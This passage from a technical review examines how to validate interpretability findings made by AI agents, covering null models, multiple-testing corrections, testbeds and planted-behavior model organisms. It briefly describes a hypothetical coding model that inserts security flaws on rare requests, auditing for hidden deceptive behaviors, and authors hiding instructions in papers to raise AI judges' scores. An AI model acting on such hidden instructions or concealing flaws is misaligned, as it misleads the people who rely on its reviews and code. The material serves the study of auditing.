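### Clear circuits that the model doesn't use

Some researchers train transformers in which most weights are zero, so that the circuits will be small and easy to read. They find these circuits by *pruning*, an automated search that removes parts of the model while keeping its performance on a task high. A replication found circuits that were easy to read but didn't match what the model was doing.

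In one test, the task was to continue a sentence with "when" if the person named in it was a woman and "is" if the person was a man. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The pruning had in effect built a new mechanism out of the model's parts.

Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Same-gender sentences would therefore make a good held-out test. Comparing the pruned circuit's activations with the original model's would also help, because some nodes responded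 to different things in the two.

The replication blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Any agent that searches for the smallest circuit with a high score could run into the same problem. (Comparison with random circuits, a subject for the next section, is another defense.)

### Proof over a stated region

All these tests use a sample of inputs. A stricter alternative is to prove that the circuit agrees with the model on every input in a defined region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input. A verifier program then tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance everywhere in the region.

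The tests used small image-recognition networks. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. Circuits found with the verifier always did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on one dataset.

A similar proof can cover every value the replaced components could have across a region of inputs, so the result depends less on one choice of ablation. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by replacing components with zeros or averages passed this test.

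The main drawback is speed. For that dataset, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes with the verifier and a quarter of a second without it. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Work on transformers is narrower still. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) covers small circuits over a declared set of inputs, not whole language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend observations about attention on one input to a bounded set of perturbations around it.

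"Certified" can also refer to other guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the search returns the same circuit after limited changes to its dataset. This doesn't show that the circuit agrees with the model on new inputs.

### What the unexplained remainder could contain

For safety, the part of the model an explanation leaves out may matter more than the part it covers. Suppose a coding model inserts a security flaw into its code on one request in a thousand. A circuit that explains only the model's normal behavior could match it on 99.9% of requests. If none of the test requests trigger the flaw, the match could be 100%, so raising the threshold wouldn't help. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that an explanation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

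More test cases help, but they can't establish that an explanation covers all of a model's behavior. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves, for an idealized kind of transformer, that allowing one extra attention head and slightly more width can increase the number of examples needed to confirm what a model computes from a manageable number to one exponential in the length of the input. This is a worst-case result, and it applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Looking inside the model can provide more information, but only about the parts examined.

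The unexplained part of a model's behavior can be hard to examine. In the in-context learning study, the unexplained contribution from the first 20 layers came from hundreds of heads, each with an effect of a few thousandths. Removing these heads together lowered the margin by only 0.07 to 0.17, but Gao and Gao couldn't assign them a role.

An explanation should not have to account for all of a model's behavior, since almost no finding would pass. A circuit with 90% faithfulness can be good evidence that a model uses a certain mechanism, and the other 10% may not matter to someone studying grammar. The claim that a model contains no mechanism for deception requires fuller coverage, because a single exception would make it false.

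For claims of that kind, the tester should look for the inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree most, and report the largest disagreement as well as the average. The acceptable level of disagreement depends on the consequences of being wrong. The report should also state which inputs the search covered, because even a perfect score applies only to those inputs.

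## Null models, multiple testing and rival explanations

A flexible enough search can find a plausible circuit or feature in almost any network, including one that has learned nothing. A checker should therefore ask whether the same analysis would have produced a similar finding if the claimed mechanism were absent. To help answer this, the checker can run the analysis on a *null model*, which is a system known to lack the mechanism, such as a network with random weights, and compare the results.

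### The dead salmon

The best-known null model is a dead salmon. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes putting the salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it what emotion each person felt. The researchers compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 small volumes, or voxels. A voxel counted as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

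With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none passed, even at much looser thresholds. But Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant brain-scan studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 made no such correction.

The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several were statistically significant at the 5% level. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

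Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe. In a larger experiment, probes on the trained BERT and on 100 copies with random weights beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, and the trained model was not significantly better than the copies at any layer. Even a random network passes on information about which words it received, and a review's words reveal a lot about its sentiment. The trained BERT may well compute sentiment, but the probe's accuracy isn't good evidence that it does.

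Null models can also support a finding. One study used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. Its null models kept the trained word representations but randomized the layers after them. By the last layers, probes on the trained model clearly outperformed probes on the null models, so the trained layers had added something beyond the word representations.

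Feature labels have the same weakness as probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic scores for the feature labels were similar to those for trained models. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the model learned to use the features.

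### Choosing a null model

The comparison becomes a statistical test if the checker runs the analysis on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The test can take little compute, since many null models require no training.

The right null model depends on the claim. A fully random GPT-2 would be too easy a comparison for the claim that head 9.9 is a name mover, because it can't do the indirect-object task. A checker could instead randomize only layer 9 without telling the agent. If the agent still reported a name mover in that layer, it would be inventing the finding or reciting it from memory.

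Null models deal with only some of the ways an explanation can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the random seed or the sample, or nobody corrected for multiple tests | Repeated runs, error bars and corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the model poorly | Reporting the error that remains |
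| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More discriminating interventions, or reporting all the explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment, so the report says that the model computes it | Null models |

The paper recommends that a report specify the behavior and inputs it covers, the kind of explanation it allows and how it measures error. The report should also give the remaining error and the uncertainty, compare the result with null models, and list the other explanations that are still possible. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Agents often explore and test in the same session, so their records need to mark where testing starts.

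### Two hundred hypotheses

Suppose an agent tests 200 hypotheses, and each false one has a 5% chance of passing. If none is true, about ten will pass. If 20 are true and the tests detect 80% of those, 16 true and 9 false hypotheses will pass, so 36% of the accepted findings will be wrong.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of accepting even one false finding below 5%, but it also rejects many true findings.

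The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of accepted findings that are false. The checker sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ (k / number of tests) × 5%

The first k findings pass. With 200 tests, a single strong result needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less, but if 40 results have p-values of 0.01 or less, all 40 pass.

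Correction also increases the number of null models the checker needs. Twenty are enough for one test at the 5% level, but a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests requires at least 3,999.

These methods work only if the checker knows how many hypotheses the agent tried. Suppose the agent tests 200 hypotheses, all false, and reports only its ten best results. A checker who corrects for ten tests will use a threshold of 0.005. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one false finding passes is 63% instead of the intended 5%. This is another reason to log every hypothesis, including abandoned ones.

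*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real agents make false discoveries. The agents looked for patterns in models' outputs rather than their internals, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When agents relied on their own judgment instead of statistical tests, an estimated 40% to 95% of their discoveries were false, based on attempts to replicate each one with 100 new queries.

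They then had the agents use half their queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them. They decided which hypotheses passed using a version of Benjamini–Hochberg based on e-values, the kind of running evidence score that He and colleagues used for circuits. With 200 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single finding needs a score of at least 2,000 to pass alone, but ten can pass together if each scores at least 200. The procedure controls the false discovery rate even when hypotheses overlap, as an agent's often do. The rate fell to around the target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

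Part of this loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, corrects for the number actually tested, and it found more true patterns than comparable methods. But in its standard form, the agent is allowed to see only a coarse grade of the evidence when choosing what to test next. This would seriously restrict an interpretability agent, which learns by reading detailed results and revising its hypotheses. Madras and colleagues leave open how to handle revised hypotheses and reused data.

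### Testing circuits against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for circuits into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random example. With the tolerance used, the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
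- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit. They applied a Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections.

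| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers had hard-coded | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (supply the next variable name) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hard-coded circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. But passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test detected no problem, and a small sample makes that more likely. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real problem. The equivalence test also counts wins regardless of size, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in an average faithfulness score.

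A circuit can fail all three tests and still be more faithful than chance would explain. The researchers also compared each circuit with 100 random ones made of complete paths through the model. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. It failed minimality because about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect. The results are compatible with the claim that these heads account for much of the model's behavior on this task, but not with the claim that the circuit is exactly the mechanism.

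Comparisons based on removal were less reliable. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, removing the indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros instead.

Random circuits have since become a common check. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, the circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random ones, and searches on three different samples found largely the same connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that each of its 75 circuits beat 100 random ones of the same size. That test was easier to pass than Shi and colleagues', because the random connections didn't have to form a path from input to output.

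Random paths are a weak comparison for a circuit that a search has optimized. A fairer comparison would be the best circuit the same search finds in a null model, or for a task the model never learned.

### Several explanations for one network

Null models can't decide between two explanations that both beat chance. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. Many circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also passed a strict causal test, in which changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching neurons must always have the same effect.

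Redundancy is one cause of rival explanations. If a network has two identical pathways and either is enough to produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful and minimal. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two single-pathway circuits are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through such a case and finds that interventions on single components can settle it.

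### The group-composition dispute

Researchers have run into this problem in practice. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. Small networks can learn to predict the result for any pair. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group, so the task is called *group composition*.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. According to *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), the network instead sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and uses these classes to rule out wrong answers. The coset paper argues that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well, and that some evidence fits only cosets.

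In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both papers had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors inside the network, which explains why the neurons show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

To test the accounts, the researchers trained 100 networks and tried to turn each account into a proof of a network's minimum accuracy that was faster than checking every input. The coset account never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time of a full check. It guaranteed 0% for roughly half, but many of those networks departed from the account in ways the researchers could identify. A failed proof is weaker evidence than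 a successful one, because the coset account contains real observations and still guaranteed nothing.

They also repeated the coset paper's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was false, and the results pointed in the same direction as in the coset paper. This network was in effect a null model, and the similar results showed that the interventions were weak evidence for the coset account. An agent with two candidate explanations should look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

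*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since studied the task using mathematical theory. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that both original papers had passed peer review. They want a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications, failed results and criticisms after publication.

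### Different circuits, same computation

Two different circuits can implement the same mechanism, so they aren't always rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied a task in which models continue a sequence of words that appeared earlier in the prompt. It searched for circuits separately with rare and common words, and found different ones. That difference alone doesn't show that the models handle rare words by a special mechanism.

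But when they added the connections found for only one frequency range to a shared core, accuracy in the other ranges rose 81% to 97% as much as it did in that range. Repeated searches within one range also found different circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same range shared an average of 39% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for two circuits from different ranges. The search was apparently picking one of many circuits that perform the same task.

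The researchers also ran the reverse of a null-model test. They trained small models to follow two different rules, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that their method detected the difference. This makes the method's failure to find a special mechanism for rare words more convincing, although it could still have missed very small effects or differences inside individual components.

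An agent that reports "the" circuit after one search therefore claims too much. It should repeat the search, test each circuit under the other conditions, and give more weight to the connections that most searches find.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should disclose their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the evidence points to one mechanism and not another. They list three for the indirect-object circuit: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching doesn't activate unused pathways, and the difference between the two names' scores captures the behavior. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found are evidence about the first assumption.

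An audit of ten interpretability papers found none with a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them partly. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more partly did so. One person rated the papers, and the sample wasn't random. A follow-up with two raters found no such section in any of 30 papers, but the raters read only abstracts and basic publication details, so this result is unsurprising.

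The proposed remedy doesn't depend on these counts. A report should state whether its claim is causal, name the method that supports it, and number the assumptions. For each important assumption, it should include a test or describe what evidence would count against the assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. That risk is greater with agents because they can write a plausible list of assumptions for any finding, so a checker should look mainly at which assumptions the agent tested.

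### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatist would reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues consider this view and suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts a model's behavior or helps people control it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also pragmatic but warns that tests of usefulness need null models and error bars too.

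The pragmatic reply works when all the explanations that fit lead to the same decision. If ten circuits for copying words make the same predictions about the inputs and interventions that matter, a user can rely on those predictions without choosing a circuit. But the two explanations of the neuron in the translation example lead to opposite conclusions about bias, so anyone checking the model for bias has to rule one out.

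## Test models whose mechanism is known in advance

Evaluators use a null model to check whether an analysis finds mechanisms that don't exist. They also need to check whether an agent can correctly explain a real mechanism, and for this they use a *testbed*, a model or task whose correct explanation they already know. The published account of head 9.9 can't fully serve this purpose because it may be incomplete, so some researchers build the mechanism themselves.

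### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

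One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages these marks up to and including the current position.

The compiler maps which operations depend on which and lists the values each could produce. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head and places it in a layer after the operations it depends on. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, then writes out the weights. In the example, an MLP marks the "x" tokens and a head in the next layer averages the marks. An evaluator can compare an agent's explanation with the program line by line.

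However, compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained models seem to pack many features into overlapping directions. An agent could do well on compiled models just by looking for nonzero weights and activations.

### Training a network to match the program

*InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), makes the models more natural by training new networks to use the same mechanism as a program. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 use mechanisms defined by compiled programs, and the other uses a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

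Training rewards the network for giving the right output, for responding to interventions as the program would, and for keeping its answer unchanged when activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from another input. To illustrate the second requirement, suppose the input is "x a c x" but the marks come from "a x c c". The program would then output 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the network has to do the same when the matching MLP's activations come from "a x c c". Gupta and colleagues found that without the third requirement, components outside the circuit often affected the output, so the supposedly known circuit was not the whole mechanism.

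The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network, and an automated circuit search behaved more like it does on ordinary networks than it did on compiled ones. But which components matter still depends on the type of intervention. When the researchers replaced activations with averages, only components in the known circuit mattered. When they used zeros instead, some components outside it mattered too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that replacing activations with zeros may be an unreliable test.

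Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", since a method that fails on such small models, with one task each, should not be trusted on large ones. This is plausible, but a method can also fail because of how the testbed was built. Two of the search methods they tested rely on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to tiny changes. These methods did poorly, possibly because the special training had made the gradients unusually small.

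### Agents on circuits with known answers

AgenticInterpBench, which Khan and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether agents can explain such models. It uses 84 of the circuits and leaves out the indirect-object task because agents may remember the answer. The researchers wrote reference explanations for 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads) by tracing each part of a circuit back to its program.

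Their HyVE agent receives the circuit and five examples of the task. For each component, it observes the activations and tests up to three hypotheses. It then describes the component's role, chooses one of five tags for it, and describes the task as a whole. The lower of the two judge models' grades agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
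|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tags correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the tags apply only to MLPs and two only to heads. The most common tag for an MLP is "mapper" (it transforms each position separately), which is correct for 72 of the 120. The most common for a head is "aggregator" (it summarizes several positions), which is correct for 32 of the 43. Always giving these two answers would be right 64% of the time without any experiments, so Qwen's 67% is barely better than guessing from the component type.

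The task scores have a similar problem, because agents can guess the task from the examples. GPT-4 wrote the programs behind these circuits, including those from TracrBench, a collection that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The programs cover familiar exercises such as counting and sorting, which other language models may easily recognize. The scores for role descriptions are the most informative of these, and the best agent earned only 0.59, with half credit for partly correct answers.

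### Where the agents went wrong

The hypotheses usually fitted the observations. Khan and colleagues checked the hypotheses for 17 components by hand. With each of the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 followed fully from what the agent had observed, but with Qwen only seven did.

The plans for validating those hypotheses were weaker. Human raters scored them from 0 to 2, and the averages were 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. The raters agreed only moderately, so small differences between these averages mean little.

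In the program that counts "x" tokens, the head that calculates their fraction should attend equally to every position so far, because if it attended only to the "x" tokens, the average would always be 1. One agent nevertheless reported that the head prefers "x" tokens. A validation plan for this head was to ablate it and check whether the output changed with the true fraction. That would show that the head matters, but the result could be the same whether or not it attended equally to every position.

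Some good plans also failed because the code didn't run. GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did because so many of its runs failed. Most of the errors were simple, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, or positions that were off by one because the agent forgot the marker at the start of the input. Better tools could prevent many of these errors, and newer models probably make fewer of them.

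Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage and kept the agents' first hypotheses. The share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but only from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. The agents could therefore reach most of their scores without testing.

An agent without HyVE's fixed steps often skipped causal tests. Claude Code, a general coding agent, attempted 31 of the tasks with the same information and Claude model as HyVE. It performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed from the examples without loading the model. Yet it described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, in about 77% of cases. Grading only the final answer would not reveal this difference, so evaluators should also check the record for a relevant intervention.

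### Ten components in a natural model

Testbed results are useful for accepting findings only if agents that do well on testbeds also do well on naturally trained models. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, using a circuit for adding three numbers. Another team had published the circuit in 2025, after the agents' reported training cutoff.

They selected ten components. Five were heads that carry one of the numbers to the final position, and one was an MLP that contributes to the calculation. The other four had outputs that seemed to point to the answer but contributed little to the model's accuracy. For example, the logit lens ranked the right answer among the top five outputs of the last MLP in 57% of cases, but ablating that MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Three people rated each agent's role descriptions, and the majority rating was final.

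| Agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best role descriptions on the benchmark, although Claude was only 0.01 behind. In Llama, Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's output correlated with the answer. The benchmark gave agents little practice at avoiding this mistake, since every component they had to explain belonged to the circuit. HyVE's standard instructions also describe the listed components as causally relevant. If the researchers kept that wording for Llama, it was misleading about the decoys. But there were only four decoys and Gemini was wrong about seven components, so the decoys can't account for all its errors.

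Claude's analysis of head 16.1 shows what a good test can add. Claude first proposed that this head was a main carrier of the third number, but found that ablating it had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and tested this by ablating it together with the two stronger heads. In the researchers' own tests, removing the two stronger heads left accuracy at 41%, and removing head 16.1 as well lowered it to 12%.

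A single clear failure among the ten components is enough to show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good explanations elsewhere, but ten components are too few to estimate precisely how often agents will succeed. If the components were an independent random sample, 8 correct out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The gap between Claude and Gemini would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.005), but the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

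The components weren't an independent sample, though. They came from one circuit for one task, several had similar roles, and one recurring error, such as trusting the logit lens, could make several answers wrong. The researchers also had to work out the reference roles using interventions on 99 sums, so the reference answers are less certain than those for a compiled program. A convincing study of transfer would need many natural circuits, and the benchmark would need its own decoys.

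### Testing the acceptance tests

Evaluators can also use known mechanisms to check the tests themselves. A good faithfulness score should be higher for the true circuit than for a damaged one of the same size.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on ten InterpBench models and four circuits that humans had found in natural models, including the indirect-object circuit. They damaged each circuit by replacing some of its parts with others from outside it. They then looked for pairs of circuits in which the more faithful one gave the model's answer less often on new prompts.

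Replacing the activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts led faithfulness to score the worse of two damaged circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs on the InterpBench tasks and 4.4% to 7.8% on the natural circuits. Replacing them with zeros raised these figures to between 8% and 70% on InterpBench and between 19% and 53% on the natural circuits. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness with zeros scored the worse circuit above the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons. On average, those circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known mechanism did.

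The comparison is somewhat biased against using zeros, because Geng and colleagues always used replacements from other prompts when measuring performance on new prompts. But the InterpBench models give a separate reason to trust that measure, since their known circuits matched the full models' answers at least 97% of the time. The results suggest that testbeds can expose the same weakness that affects natural circuits. They also show that an error rate measured on one task does not reliably predict the error rate on another.

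### When the answer is only about behavior

In other testbeds, the known answer covers what a system does but not how it does it. *FIND*, by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), contains over 2,000 functions that an agent can run but not look inside. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others respond to a concept, such as road transport, or look up a fact, such as a country's capital. Many have hidden exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for any country in South America.

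The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4, failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. It often found the general rule but missed an exception. It also tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds only to arachnids. When the researchers supplied some relevant examples at the start, its success on concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. However, GPT-4 did equally well when given the examples without running any experiments.

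GPT-4's score depended heavily on the grading method. For functions on text, it scored 82% when a judge model used its description to pick the real input and output from three options. When the test was instead to run code GPT-4 had written to reproduce the function, only 23% of its attempts matched exactly. A vague description is often enough to pick the right option, so agents should have to predict exact outputs where possible.

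FIND can test whether an agent chooses good inputs and notices exceptions, which both matter for feature labels, but it can't test claims about mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) shows why with two programs, compiled by Tracr, that detect the letters "ab". One uses a single joint rule, while the other separately checks whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. The two models gave identical answers at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences tested. An agent that studied only their behavior couldn't tell them apart, so including pairs like this would make a benchmark much harder to pass by guessing.

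### Planted behaviors

Larger testbeds usually consist of language models that researchers have trained to behave in an odd or harmful way, often called *model organisms*. The agent has to discover the behavior. (These tests, called auditing games, also measure whether interpretability tools are useful, which a later section covers.) Model organisms are closer to the models people want to check, but researchers know only what behavior they trained in, not which heads or features produce it. An agent can therefore get full marks without explaining any mechanism.

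Sometimes it is unclear whether a model even has the behavior that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviors. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An agent that reported nothing unusual about one of the other six might lose points for a correct answer.

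*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that the model should also remain as capable as the original, or it will reveal little about ordinary models. According to its review, an influential auditing study from 2025 reported only how often the planted behavior appeared.

The way researchers plant a behavior can also make it unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favor Italian food, or to bring up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often. They then searched for the behaviors with several techniques, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

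Success varied widely between training methods, and the method that made one quirk easiest to find often didn't do the same for another. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterward. They were also hard to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's responses. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. This may be because the training texts used to plant a quirk have an unnatural style, which leaves traces that an imitator doesn't pick up.

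These models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to deception in a large model. But testing an agent only on models made in one way could badly overstate its chance of finding a behavior that arose naturally. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models made in several ways, including imitators. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will help with natural ones.

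### Newer testbeds

Testbeds published since June 2026 fill some of these gaps. The story-writing model in *Sparse Transformer*, released in October, works with more natural text than compiled models do. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time, so researchers know which units make up the MLP's output. *Sparse Transformer* uses this to compare sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild the MLP's output, with *transcoders*, which learn to imitate the MLP itself. The transcoder's features matched the real units with an average score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, and the autoencoder's averaged 0.47. But nobody designed the neurons' meanings, so the model is a better test of methods for finding features than of the labels agents give them.

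*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes how to write exact circuits into the weights of an ordinary language model without further training. This could give evaluators a known mechanism surrounded by the unrelated activity of a natural model. They would still need to check whether the added circuit stands out from the rest of the model, as compiled weights tend to.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested newer agents under harder conditions. Its ten reading tasks require agents to work from a network's weights without running it, for instance to identify what a small network was trained to control or which concept a larger one learned from extra training. To keep agents from relying on memory, the benchmark can retrain the networks and rearrange their internal dimensions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. These scores may be underestimates,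 because runs that an automated audit flagged for breaking the rules counted as zero pending human review, which had not yet happened.

The scores suggest that agents have improved quickly at extracting information from small networks. But in most of the example tasks, an agent has to find what a network learned or where a component is, which it can do without explaining how the network computes its output. GPT-6.1 Sol also attempted each task only once, so a second attempt could give a noticeably different score.

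## Review by other AI models and the errors they share

Testbeds show how often an agent is right when someone already knows the answer. A new finding has no known answer to compare it with, so researchers often have another language model review it. The value of this review depends largely on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent and the other reviewers.

### Refuting a finding and grading a report

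The simplest kind of AI review has a judge model read a report and grade it. *Adversarial review* is more demanding. The reviewer has access to the code and the model under study, and it gets credit only for showing that the finding is wrong. If a report claims that head 9.9 is a name mover, a grader would judge whether the report's evidence seems sufficient. An adversarial reviewer would run the model on sentences to find ones where the head attends to the right name but writes something else.

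MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts much less often when it couldn't run code. Bai and colleagues note that some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to get higher scores from AI judges. They also say their checker found more problems without its fixed checklist, though they did not measure this.

A reviewer that earns credit only for objections may invent them, so an objection should count only if it comes with evidence that others can check. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 100 code changes and another copy criticized the reviews. In one case the critic found a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. With no evidence required, the pair scored 0.457 for agreement with human reviewers' comments (1 is perfect), compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. When the reviewer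 had to cite code to settle each objection, the pair's score rose to 0.533. Qiu and Gill wrote this rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on new code.

### Three premises

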